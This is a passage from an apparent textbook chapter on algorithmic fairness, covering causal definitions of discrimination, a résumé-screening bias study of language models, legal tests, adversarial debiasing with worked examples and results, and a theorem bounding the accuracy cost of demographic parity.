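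A causal graph represents this with arrows from causes to effects. One path runs directly from sex to admission, and would exist if admissions staff treated men and women differently. Another runs from sex through choice of department to admission. The table allows a rough estimate of how much each path contributes to the 14-percentage-point gap.

If the women had applied to the departments in the same proportions as the men, and each department had kept its admission rate for women, about 51 per cent of the women would have got in, 21 points more than did. By this calculation, the path through department choice accounts for 21 points in the men's favour, and the direct path for 7 points in the women's favour. But the calculation can also start from the men. If they had applied in the same proportions as the women, 30 per cent would have got in, the same as the women. Department choice then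 accounts for the whole 14-point gap and the direct path for none of it.

Both answers are legitimate. They differ mainly because department A admitted women at a much higher rate than men, and this gap affects the result more if many women apply there. Averaging the two answers gives men an advantage of 17.7 points through department choice and women a direct advantage of 3.5 points. The departments did not favour men overall in either calculation.

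This does not rule out discrimination by the university, because the figures don't account for applicants' qualifications. If the women who applied to department A were much stronger than the men, the department could have discriminated against them even while admitting 82 per cent of them. Women's choice of department may also reflect unfair treatment. Bickel and colleagues blamed earlier schooling and socialization for steering women towards crowded fields, but if some departments had a reputation for treating women badly, the university would bear part of the responsibility.

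### Resolving variables and proxy discrimination

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls a variable resolving if the protected attribute influences it in a way "that we accept as non-discriminatory". Someone who judges that department choice excuses the gap is treating department choice as a resolving variable. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if some path leads to it from the protected attribute without passing through a resolving variable.

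This scheme has causal versions of two familiar statistical measures. If no variable is resolving, the scheme forbids every path from group to prediction, which gives the causal version of demographic parity. If the true label is the only resolving variable, this gives the causal version of equalized odds. Choosing between the two measures is therefore like deciding whether to accept the ways group membership affects the outcome itself.

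Resolving variables suit a sceptic, who distrusts every path until someone justifies it. Kilbertus and colleagues also describe a more permissive approach, which accepts every path except those through a proxy. Their use of "proxy" is narrower than the usual one. The protected attribute must influence the proxy, and the developer must have decided that it should not affect the prediction. A prediction is free of proxy discrimination if setting the proxy P to any value leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged:

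P(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = P(Ŷ | do(P = p′)), for all values p and p′

The symbol "do" means that someone sets the value, as an experimenter would, instead of observing it. Replacing the name on a résumé is such an intervention, so a matched-pair test measures part of what the definition describes.

Removing the proxy from the inputs is enough only if it does not affect the other inputs. Suppose living in certain districts lowers a person's credit score by 40 points because local banks offer worse terms, and a lender decides that this should not count. If the lender deletes the district from the data, the missing 40 points are still missing from the credit score. In the linear case, Kilbertus and colleagues' solution is to predict from

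X − βP

where X is the credit score, P is 1 for people in those districts and 0 for everyone else, and β is the effect of the district on the score, here −40. The formula gives the residents their 40 points back, which the lender can do only by using the district.

Estimating β is difficult. If the average score in those districts is 60 points lower, the other 20 may reflect differences between the residents that are unrelated to the local banks. Estimating a causal effect requires an experiment or assumptions about what else differs. A sceptical lender would also want to remove any influence of race on the credit score that does not pass through a resolving variable. In general, that requires using race itself, and a lender without access to it may have to stop using the credit score.

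### The same person in another group

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, apply the causal approach to individuals. A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Formally, for someone with inputs x in group a,

P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other group a′. The subscript A←a′ means that the group changes to a′, along with everything that the group causes. Whatever the group does not cause stays the same.

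Their example is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. People of a certain race prefer red cars too, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. Suppose a driver's liking for red cars is X = U + A, where U is aggressiveness, which the insurer cannot observe, and A is 1 for that race and 0 for everyone else. Take a driver with A = 1 and X = 2. The calculation has three steps:

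1. Infer what the insurer cannot see. Here U = 2 − 1 = 1.
2. Change A to 0 and leave U alone.
3. Recalculate the rest. X becomes 1.

An insurer that sets its prices by X alone would charge this driver less in the imagined world, so its prices are unfair even though it never uses race. If it used X − A instead, it would recover U and charge the driver the same price in both worlds. Kusner and colleagues point out that an ordinary linear regression on both X and A does this automatically, so removing the protected attribute would make a fair model unfair.

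A developer can guarantee counterfactual fairness by using only information that group membership does not influence, but this is a severe restriction. If prejudiced employers make it harder for one group to find work, and unemployment makes people default on loans, repayment depends on group membership. Even a model that predicted every repayment correctly would then violate counterfactual fairness, although it would satisfy equalized odds. Kusner and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since the lender would otherwise pass on the effects of the employers' prejudice. The lender might object that it still has to bear the losses when borrowers default.

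The definition also forbids influence through choice of department at Berkeley. Path-specific fairness instead lets the developer forbid some paths and permit others. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that a decision is fair in this sense if it would have been the same had the person's group differed only along the forbidden paths. If every path is forbidden, path-specific fairness is the same as counterfactual fairness, according to *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022).

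A protected attribute can influence a single input in both acceptable and unacceptable ways. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) analyses a linear model in which the attribute affects an input L both directly, which is acceptable, and through another input M, which is not. In a lending case, L could be a person's income and M the job they were offered. The recorded income mixes the two influences, so the lender has to remove the unacceptable part and keep the rest. This requires an estimate for every arrow in the causal graph.

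### Two situations with identical data

In Kusner's insurance example, the causal graph is given. Hardt and colleagues showed that it may be impossible to infer the graph from data alone. They constructed two situations that call for different moral judgements but produce exactly the same statistics. In lending terms, half of the applicants in both situations belong to group 1 and half to group −1, and 88 per cent of group 1 repay, compared with 12 per cent of group −1.

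In the first situation, group membership affects repayment in ways the lender cannot observe. The lender also has a record of each applicant's financial activity, X₂, which averages 1 for people who repay and −1 for people who do not, with bell-curve noise of variance 1. The best prediction combines the two clues:

P(repay) = σ(2(A + X₂))

The best score is therefore A + X₂, and two people with the same financial record get different scores because they belong to different groups.

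In the second situation, repayment depends only on wealth, X₃. Group 1 is wealthier on average, but anyone with wealth X₃ repays with probability σ(2X₃), whatever their group. The best score is X₃, so people with the same wealth get the same score.

Hardt and colleagues chose the distribution of wealth in each group to match the distribution of A + X₂ (group plus record) exactly. In both situations, someone with a score of 1 has an 88 per cent chance of repaying. In the first, that person could be a member of group 1 with an average record of 0 or a member of group −1 with an excellent record of 2, while in the second, they have a wealth of 1 and could belong to either group. The lender's tables of groups, scores and repayments are the same in both situations.

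Many people would call the first score profiling and accept the second. But the joint distribution of groups, scores and labels is the same in both situations, so any measure that uses only that distribution must give the same result for both. Both scores violate equalized odds. To satisfy it in the second situation, the lender would have to use X₃ − A, which gives members of group 1 lower scores than equally wealthy members of group −1. Both scores satisfy calibration by group, including the one that uses group membership directly.

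Looking at the inputs does not solve the problem. Suppose the data contain A, X₂ and X₃, and X₃ always equals A + X₂. In the first situation, X₃ is just a calculated sum. In the second, X₃ is wealth, and X₂ is calculated by subtracting the group variable A from it. The data are identical in both situations, so no measure computed from the inputs, labels, predictions and groups can distinguish them. The lender could find out which situation holds by giving money to randomly selected applicants. This would raise the repayment rate in the second situation, where wealth causes repayment.

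Kilbertus and colleagues used the same pair of situations to prove that no measure based only on observed data can determine in general whether the best predictor shows unresolved discrimination. The two situations match only because their numbers were chosen precisely, and researchers can sometimes infer causal structure from data by assuming that such coincidences do not occur. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that these coincidences arise naturally when someone designs a predictor, because the designer may choose weights that make one path cancel another.

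### Qualifications and proxies in résumé screening

*PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) applied path-specific analysis to language models that score job applicants. Most earlier tests changed only the name on a résumé. That isolates the effect of the name but cannot show how much of a gap between real groups comes from differences in education or experience.

Yu and colleagues generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations from American population statistics. They took realistic combinations of sex, race, age, state and education from census survey data, years of experience from a long-running household survey, first names from social security records, and surnames from the census. They then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé, so that differences in writing style could not affect the result. The models scored each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100.

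The analysis divides the effect of sex or race on the score into three parts. One part runs through education and experience, which Yu and colleagues treat as legitimate qualifications. Another runs through the applicant's name and state, which they treat as proxies. The rest is the direct effect. As in the Berkeley example, the size of each part depends on the order of the calculation, so they average the results from the two orders.

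They tested four models on each combination of five occupations, two protected attributes and three formats (text, an image of the résumé, and an image with a photograph of the applicant), which makes 120 cases. Their five patterns can overlap:

| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct effect, although the résumé did not state the protected attribute or include a photograph | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects that cancel out, leaving no detectable total effect | 6 of 120 |
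| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

Comparing average scores would not have revealed the second pattern or distinguished the third from the fourth. Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

The most common results are also the hardest to interpret. When a résumé does not state a person's sex, a model can only infer it, so any influence of sex must pass through another input, such as the name. Yu and colleagues still call this influence direct if the qualifications and proxies they measured do not account for it. They also combined rare values of some inputs into broader categories before estimating the effects. If that blurred the differences between individual names, some of the influence of names could appear in the direct effect.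 An employer would object to both the direct effect and the effect through proxies, but the boundary between them may not be precise.

The patterns with six cases each also require caution. Yu and colleagues count an effect as present when its 95 per cent confidence interval excludes zero. When there is no effect, this still happens by chance in about one test in 20. They have not yet checked their method on models with a deliberately planted bias.

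The researchers acknowledge that dividing inputs into qualifications and proxies is a choice. Their analysis counts a degree as a qualification, but the job may not require one, and access to universities is unequal. It counts an applicant's state of residence as a proxy, but an employer may need someone nearby. Moving an input from one list to the other can change whether the same measured effect counts as acceptable or discriminatory.

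### Can race or sex change on its own?

All these methods refer to what would happen if a person's race or sex were different. Critics doubt that this has a clear meaning. A researcher can give a patient a drug or withhold it, but cannot assign someone a race at random. Even in a thought experiment, it is unclear what else about the person should stay the same.

Suppose a Black applicant grew up in a segregated district and attended its schools. If only her skin colour changes in the comparison, it leaves out most of the ways race has affected her life. If her district, schools and family wealth change as well, it is hard to say in what sense the other person is still her. And if belonging to a race partly consists in living under such conditions, the conditions are not separate effects that an arrow in a causal diagram could connect to race. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical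 Machine Learning* (2021) makes a related point about Kusner and colleagues' definition. Developers can't apply it until they choose which imagined worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to the actual world. Two developers who choose differently can reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

Kilbertus and colleagues accept that changing race or sex is notoriously hard to conceptualize, especially for an individual, so they define discrimination in terms of proxies such as names, languages spoken at home and visual features, some of which a researcher can change. This approach works well for testing a finished model. A résumé screener receives only cues to a person's race, so replacing those cues changes everything about race that the screener could have used. Keita and colleagues did this for gender by changing names and descriptive wording.

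The reply works less well for judging the history behind an applicant's qualifications, because changing the name on a résumé cannot show how much better the applicant's education would have been without segregation. A developer needs a causal model of society to estimate that, and the model may be wrong. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that such a model at least makes explicit the assumptions behind intuitive ideas of fairness, and warns that ideas at odds with the real causes can lead to undesirable outcomes. A lender who says that income is a resolving variable makes a claim that others can dispute, whereas reporting only that the model satisfies equalized odds leaves a similar commitment unstated.

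Much of the disagreement is therefore about responsibility. An employer can reasonably be expected to ignore names, but whether it must also compensate for unequal schools is a political question. Even people who agree on an accurate causal graph could disagree about it.

### Legal tests

Courts and legislatures have their own ways of separating acceptable disparities from unacceptable ones. American discrimination law, for example, distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, associates disparate treatment with how a decision is made and disparate impact with its outcome.

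A model can produce equal outcomes through an unequal process. For example, it might favour women on one input and penalise them on another, so that the two effects cancel. Ferrara proposes a test in which an auditor calculates how much each input contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to predict the person's group from those contributions. If the second model does better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the first treats the groups differently. This is a strict standard, because a model can fail it even when it always gives equal credit for equal experience. If one group has more work experience on average, experience will contribute more to its members' scores, and the second model may detect that difference.

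Disparate impact covers practices that appear neutral but disproportionately disadvantage a protected group. According to Yu and colleagues, a case under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, begins with the plaintiff showing a disparity. A common rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, treats a selection rate below 80 per cent of the other group's as a warning sign. The six Berkeley departments admitted women at about two thirds of the men's rate, so an employer with the same figures would fall below that threshold. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Under a further step that Congress added to the statute in 1991, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative practice that serves the employer's purpose with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

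Business necessity resembles a resolving variable, but the law puts the burden of proof on the employer. A developer therefore needs to do more than list education among the qualifications, as Yu and colleagues do for their analysis. The causal definitions apply to one model at a time, so they have no counterpart to the question of alternatives. In practice, that question may matter more than any of the definitions. The health program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied is not an employment case, but its replacement label shows what such an alternative can look like.

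Indirect discrimination, a similar concept in European Union law, can also be justified. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, a legal analysis from 2021, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that the law is meant to go beyond preventing new discrimination and "level the playing field" by changing the conditions that produce unequal results. They divide fairness measures into those that preserve existing bias and those that transform it, and recommend the second kind for decisions about people. Equalized odds is bias-preserving in this sense, because a model that perfectly reproduces an unequal record satisfies it. Wachter and colleagues argue that organisations using such measures may have to justify the resulting disparities. Statutes and enforcement policies change, so developers have to check the current law wherever the model will operate.

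One example is the algorithm that England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used in 2020, when the pandemic prevented students from sitting their A-levels, the exams that decide university places. The algorithm adjusted students' marks to fit their schools' past results. A school's record is a reasonable guide to how its students will do as a group, and the algorithm worked as designed when measured by how well it reproduced historical results. But it capped the marks of outstanding students at schools with weak records, and students from poorer families and ethnic minorities lost marks disproportionately. After a public outcry, officials raised marks in line with teachers' predictions for individual students. This stopped the algorithm from holding students to the results of earlier pupils, but did not address the inequalities that had held back some of the schools.

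## Removing a pattern by training against an adversary

Once people have judged that a model should not use a pattern related to group membership, deleting the protected attribute is not enough, because its proxies remain in the data and nobody can list them all. Adversarial debiasing, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, works without such a list by measuring how much the model's predictions reveal about group membership and adjusting the model to reveal less.

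### How the two models work

The developer trains two models at the same time. The predictor computes a score Ŷ for the label Y from an input X, and the adversary predicts the protected attribute A from that score. If a lender's predictor of repayment tends to give higher scores to group 1, the adversary can predict an applicant's group from the score better than chance. Training adjusts the adversary to predict the group more accurately, and it adjusts the predictor to predict repayment well while making the adversary less accurate.

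The data given to the adversary determines which fairness measure the training aims for. An adversary that receives only the prediction Ŷ can use any difference between the groups' scores, so the training aims for demographic parity. For equalized odds, the developer also gives the adversary the true label Y. If men are more often high earners, the adversary can guess sex partly from Y, and no change to the predictor can prevent that. The predictor can only remove the information Ŷ adds about the protected attribute A once Y is known, as equalized odds requires. For equal opportunity, the developer trains the adversary only on cases with a positive label.

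Ordinary training calculates a gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. Let g be the gradient of the predictor's loss and h the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the predictor's weights. Zhang and colleagues replace g with

g − proj_h g − αh

Here proj_h g is the part of g that lies along h, and α is a number the developer chooses. The term g makes the predictions more accurate. Subtracting proj_h g removes the part of that step that would affect the adversary's loss, so that better predictions do not also help the adversary. Subtracting αh increases the adversary's loss, and a larger α increases it more.

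Suppose the predictor has two weights, with g = (1, 2), h = (1, 0) and α = 0.5. The projection is (1, 0), so the formula gives (−0.5, 2) and the weights move in the opposite direction, by (0.5, −2). This reduces the predictor's loss and increases the adversary's. Without the projection, the weights would move by (−0.5, −2), which would reduce the adversary's loss despite the third term. Without the third term, the update would not increase the adversary's loss, and the predictor would probably drift towards helping the adversary because each step uses a random sample of cases.

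### What the proof guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove that the method achieves the chosen fairness measure if training settles down and certain other conditions hold. Write W for the predictor's weights, U for the adversary's and L(W, U) for the adversary's loss. Let W₀ be weights that give everyone the same score, and U₀ the best weights for an adversary that ignores the score. If training comes to rest at W* and U*, then

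L(W*, U₀) ≥ L(W*, U*) ≥ L(W₀, U*) ≥ L(W₀, U₀) = L(W*, U₀)

If the first inequality failed, the adversary's weights would move towards U₀. If the second failed, the predictor's weights would move towards W₀, which would increase the adversary's loss. The third holds because U₀ is the best choice when all scores are the same. The last two quantities are equal because an adversary that ignores the score has the same loss whatever the predictor does. The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so all the quantities in it are equal. The adversary therefore gains nothing from seeing the score.

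The rest of the proof uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty written H. The lowest loss an adversary can reach is H(A | Ŷ), the uncertainty about group membership that remains once the score is known. If this equals H(A), the uncertainty without the score, then Ŷ and A are independent and demographic parity holds. For equalized odds, the same argument compares H(A | Ŷ, Y) with H(A | Y).

The proof requires the adversary's loss to be bowl-shaped (convex) in the adversary's weights and dome-shaped (concave) in the predictor's. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most applications of neural networks violate these assumptions, and that convergence is hard to guarantee in practice. The adversary must also be powerful enough to find any relation between score and group. If it can fit only straight lines, the proof rules out only linear relations. The proof doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since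 a predictor that gives everyone the same score satisfies demographic parity.

### Cancelling a pattern by using the protected attribute

On the toy lending data, ordinary training produced σ(0.7u + 0.7r), where u is the noisy measurement of an applicant's ability to repay and r is the applicant's group. Training against an adversary for demographic parity produced roughly

σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6)

The measurement u averages 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1, so u − r has the same distribution in both groups and nobody can infer group membership from the score. But the model has to use r to cancel the effect of r on u. An applicant with u = 0 now scores 0.65 in group 0 and 0.50 in group 1, so the advantage has moved from group 1 to group 0.

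If the lender approves everyone with a score above one half, it now approves 76 per cent of each group, although only 50 per cent of group 0 repay. Accuracy falls from about 72 to about 69 per cent. Zhang and colleagues report only the formula, but these figures follow from it. A lender that is not allowed to consider group membership when making decisions could not use this model.

### Analogies and translation

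The method can also work when the data have no column for the protected attribute. Zhang and colleagues used word vectors trained on Wikipedia to complete analogies such as "man is to woman as he is to what?" The usual solution is to calculate woman − man + he and find the nearest word. Zhang and colleagues estimated a "gender direction" from the differences between the words in ten pairs, such as "he" and "she". Their predictor learned one direction to remove from its answer, while the adversary used the result to guess how far the correct answer lay along the gender direction.

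The learned direction was almost perpendicular to the gender direction without the adversary, but about 55 degrees from it with the adversary. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular, so training with the adversary had clearly brought the learned direction closer to the gender direction, though the match was far from exact.

For "he is to she as doctor is to what?", the ordinary model ranked "nurse" first, followed by "nanny", "fiancée" and "maid". The debiased model still ranked "nurse" first, but the next words were "obstetrician", "pediatrician" and "dentist", and the gap in similarity score between "nurse" and the second word fell from 0.11 to 0.02. Zhang and colleagues explain that "nurse" is the nearest word to "doctor" in these vectors, so removing gender would not change its position. The original answer combined a stereotype with a useful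 association between two medical jobs, and the association remained.

Fleisig and Fellbaum (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning*, point out that such examples are not systematic evidence. They used the same update rule to train the language model T5 to translate from English, then tested it on sentences about men and women in various occupations. In their best-known comparison, the accuracy gap between sentences about men and about women fell from 18.8 to 2.7 points out of 100 in French and from 27.5 to 2.4 in German. The quality of ordinary translations changed little. In German, however, the accuracy gap between stereotypical sentences (such as those with a male doctor) and counter-stereotypical ones grew from 1.5 to 7.3 points.

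### The Adult experiment

For the Adult census data, Zhang and colleagues aimed for equalized odds between men and women. The predictor was a logistic regression that could use sex as an input. The adversary received the score and the true income bracket, and could learn to treat the score as a yes-or-no decision.

Early versions often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. The researchers improved this by raising α as the square root of the number of training steps while reducing the predictor's step size. They describe the method as "hard to get right and often touchy", because poor settings quickly make training diverge.

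Overall accuracy fell from 86.0 to 84.5 per cent. The table uses their published counts for the 16,281 people in the test set.

| | Women, ordinary model | Women, debiased model | Men, ordinary model | Men, debiased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners correctly identified | 325 | 327 | 2,062 | 1,840 |
| High earners missed | 265 | 263 | 1,194 | 1,416 |
| Low earners wrongly predicted to be high | 120 | 313 | 697 | 533 |
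| Low earners correctly identified | 4,711 | 4,518 | 6,907 | 7,071 |
| Accuracy | 92.9% | 89.4% | 82.6% | 82.1% |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Positive predictions that were correct | 73% | 51% | 75% | 78% |

The debiased model comes close to equalized odds, and the remaining differences in error rates are small enough to be due to chance. An earlier adversarial method by Beutel and colleagues left gaps of about 15 percentage points in false positive rates and 7 in false negative rates. The gap between men and women in positive predictions also shrank, from 17.2 to 10.0 points, although the actual gap in the share of high earners was 19.1 points.

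The 1.5-point loss in accuracy is about a sixth of the ordinary model's advantage over predicting a low income for everyone.

### Equality reached by adding errors

If a harmful pattern had caused the ordinary model to overlook high-earning women, removing it should have helped the model find more of them. It found only two more. The gap in false negative rates narrowed almost entirely because the model missed 222 more high-earning men.

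The debiased model predicted a high income for 195 more women than the ordinary model did, but only two more of its positive predictions for women were correct. A random sample of 195 women from those the ordinary model had classed as low earners would have included about ten high earners. These are net changes, so the debiased model may have correctly identified some high earners the ordinary model missed, and missed others it had identified. In all, the debiased model made 249 more errors, 191 of them about women, who were a third of the test set.

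Positive predictions also became much less reliable for women than for men, though the ordinary model's positive predictions had been about equally reliable for both. Chouldechova's equation shows that some such difference is unavoidable when two groups have the same error rates but different base rates.

These results suggest that training mostly spread the errors more evenly. They do not show how, because the paper does not report how the weights changed. The predictor could have used the sex column to offset differences between men and women, as the toy model did with r. A matched-pair test that changed only the entry for sex would show whether the column directly affected the scores.

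Whether the change is an improvement depends on how the predictions are used. If a high predicted income leads to an offer of credit, women receive 195 more offers and men 386 fewer. Some women would benefit, while others might take on debts they could not repay. If a high predicted income leads to a tax audit, the extra errors are simply a burden on women. The moral assessment also depends on what the label is meant to measure. If income is a substitute for ability, and employers underpay capable women, some of the "errors" could be correct about ability.

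Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call it levelling down when a method achieves equality by making a better-off group, or everyone, worse off. They are particularly concerned about losses that don't help the disadvantaged group. The rise in missed high-earning men fits this description, since results for high-earning women barely improved. In cancer screening, a similar change would mean missing more cancers in one group without finding more in another. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that levelling down can rarely be justified in practice, and propose requiring a minimum acceptable rate for every group instead.

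Requiring equal error rates can push a model towards doing worse for the group it served better. The ordinary Adult model correctly identified 55 per cent of high-earning women, with a false positive rate of 2.5 per cent. The debiased model correctly identified 57 per cent of high-earning men, with a false positive rate of 7.0 per cent. If the model cannot do better for men, it can equalise the error rates only by doing worse for women.

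*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) makes the same argument about a different method, setting decision thresholds to achieve equalized odds. In its experiments, the method reduced overall accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, and every subgroup lost a similar amount. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) warns of a "race to the bottom" and adds a no-harm condition, measured against an ordinarily trained model. The debiased Adult model would not meet such a condition if it were judged by accuracy within each group, because it became less accurate for both men and women.

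### Information the adversary misses

Like an unsuccessful probe, an adversary that does no better than chance is weak evidence that the protected information is gone. Elazar and Goldberg tested this in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), using models trained on tweets. The adversary was trained to predict the writer's race, gender or age from the model's internal representation, while the model learned an unrelated task, such as classifying a tweet as positive or negative. They balanced the data so that random guessing would be right half the time.

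In the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy on race fell to 49.0 per cent. The researchers then froze the representation and trained a probe, which they call an attacker, to predict race from it. The attacker had the same design and training data as the adversary, but it was right 56.0 per cent of the time, and 59.7 per cent on new tweets. Without adversarial training, an attacker reached 64.5 per cent, so the method removed only some of the information. In another task, predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user, the attacker still reached 63.1 per cent.

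One likely reason is that the adversary learns from a representation that changes at every step, while the attacker trains on a fixed one. Elazar and Goldberg also found signs that rare words, which training updates less often, could still be used to predict race. Larger adversaries, a heavier weight on the adversary's loss and several adversaries at once helped in some cases, but none removed all the information. Five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy on race to 54.8 per cent, but with ten the model could not learn its main task.

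These results apply to a particular collection of tweets. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) repeated the gender and age experiments. Their attackers did better than chance on tweets from the original collection, but mostly fell to around chance on texts from other sources. The same happened with models trained without an adversary, so the attackers had probably learned quirks of the original sample. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing attackers on new samples and other kinds of text. They did not repeat the experiments on race, where the leakage had been greatest. Race was unusually easy to infer because its labels came partly from the words in the tweets.

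Adversarial training can also leave information other than demographic attributes hidden in a representation. In *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) used sentence pairs in which the second sentence alone is often enough to predict the answer. They trained an adversary to predict the answer from the representation of that sentence, and trained the main model to prevent this. The adversary eventually performed poorly, but a new classifier trained on the frozen representation did nearly as well as a model trained from the start on the second sentence alone.

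Such leakage is a greater risk when the adversary receives a whole representation than when it receives a single score, as it did in the Adult experiment. A developer can check yes-or-no predictions with a table of errors by group, but a representation contains many numbers that can retain information. The risk matters most if someone later uses the representation for another task.

### Later comparisons

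Larger studies have confirmed that the method is difficult to control. In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) ran 45,079 experiments on several methods that change how a model trains. With most methods, a stronger fairness setting produced smaller gaps between groups. With adversarial debiasing, they found no consistent relationship between the setting, the gaps and accuracy.

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) compared adversarial debiasing with a penalty added directly to the loss. On the Adult dataset, adversarial debiasing was 81.6 per cent accurate and left an average gap of 16.3 ± 7.5 percentage points between the rates of positive predictions for men and women. With the penalty, accuracy was 83.0 per cent and the gap was 2.1 ± 0.9 points. The paper introduces this penalty, so its authors had more reason to tune it well than to tune the adversary.

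Results also vary between datasets and measures. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied adversarial debiasing to three datasets and averaged the results over four kinds of model. The table gives the gaps between groups, in percentage points, before and after debiasing.

| Data and protected attribute | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
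| Adult, sex | 18.1 → 4.8 | 9.6 → 21.8 |
| Adult, race | 9.8 → 2.1 | 7.7 → 10.7 |
| COMPAS, sex | 28.4 → 34.8 | 22.1 → 26.9 |
| COMPAS, race | 28.7 → 13.7 | 23.6 → 11.3 |
| Credit, sex | 2.1 → 0.8 | 1.1 → 0.7 |
| Credit, age | 5.3 → 1.8 | 3.0 → 0.7 |

On Adult, the models moved towards demographic parity and away from equal opportunity, much like the early versions that Zhang and colleagues had to adjust. For sex in COMPAS, the gaps on both measures grew. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every row, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed these changes. Another method in the comparison, which adjusts correlations in the training data, reduced both gaps in all six cases.

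Researchers still use the method as a point of comparison. *FML-bench* (2025), a test of AI agents that carry out research, includes the task of improving on it using the COMPAS data. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests models that outline objects in pictures. Adversarial training made little or no difference on one of its datasets, but achieved the smallest gap on one measure for another dataset.

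*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why adversarial training sometimes has no effect. The study tested four models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. In a large set of mathematics answers, all four predicted less accurately for pupils eligible for free school meals or similar support. After adversarial training, the adversary did no better than chance, but this gap barely changed. In a second dataset, where the target was gender, the gap barely changed except in one model, which became far less accurate.

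When the researchers weakened the pressure against the adversary, it could learn in some models, so a programming error was unlikely. They concluded that the representations already contained little group information that the adversary could use. The remaining gap may instead come from noisier labels or less data for some groups, and removing group information from the representations would not fix either problem.

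## Calculating what equal outcome rates cost in accuracy

Training for demographic parity lowered accuracy on the toy lending data from about 72 to about 69 per cent. A better training method can avoid some but not all such losses. In 2019, Zhao and Gordon published a minimum error that applies to every method, because it depends only on the groups' base rates. They extended the result in 2022.

### The theorem and its proof

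Write p₀ and p₁ for the base rates of two groups, and Err₀ and Err₁ for the share of each group that a model classifies wrongly. If the model satisfies demographic parity, then

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

The proof has three steps:

1. Take one group. If a share p of its members have positive labels and the model gives positive predictions to a share q, the model is wrong about at least |p − q| of the group. For example, if 60 out of 100 applicants are good and an employer's model approves 50, it must have rejected at least 10 good ones. It may have made more mistakes than that, since wrong approvals and wrong rejections offset each other in the totals.
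2. Under demographic parity, q is the same in both groups. The error rates are therefore at least |p₀ − q| and |p₁ − q|.
3. On a number line, going from p₀ to q and then from q to p₁ is at least as far as going straight from p₀ to p₁. The two error rates therefore add up to at least |p₀ − p₁|.

Suppose that 60 per cent of applicants in group 0 and 40 per cent in group 1 are good. The table shows the lowest possible error rates for several approval rates.

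| Approval rate in both groups | Error in group 0 | Error in group 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 60% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 70% | 10% | 30% | 40% |

At any approval rate between the two base rates, the two groups' error rates can add up to the minimum of 20 points, but the approval rate determines how the errors are divided between the groups. At 40 per cent, the employer rejects 20 good applicants out of every 100 applicants in group 0. At 60 per cent, it approves 20 unsuitable applicants out of every 100 in group 1. Whatever rate it chooses, at least one group has an error rate of 10 per cent or more, which is half the gap between the base rates.

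The error rate across all applicants is at least the smaller group's share of the applicants multiplied by the gap in base rates. If group 1 makes up a tenth of the applicants, the minimum is only 2 per cent. The employer reaches this minimum by approving 60 per cent of each group, which leaves group 1 with an error rate of 20 per cent. Zhao and Gordon warn that overall accuracy can hide a large loss for a minority.

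### Approximate parity and representations

Few real models reach exact parity. If the approval rates differ by ε, the same proof gives

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − ε

If two groups have base rates of 60 and 40 per cent and approval rates 5 points apart, their error rates add up to at least 15 points. If the approval rates are 20 points apart, the minimum is zero, because a perfect model would produce that gap.

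Zhao and Gordon extend the result to representations. They measure how far apart two groups are in a representation Z by the total variation distance, d, which is the largest difference between the shares of the two groups that fall inside any one set of representations. A classifier that uses only Z cannot separate the groups better than Z does, so the gap between its approval rates is at most d, and its error rates for the two groups add up to at least |p₀ − p₁| − d. The paper gives similar results for two other distances, but neither is stronger than this one at exact parity.

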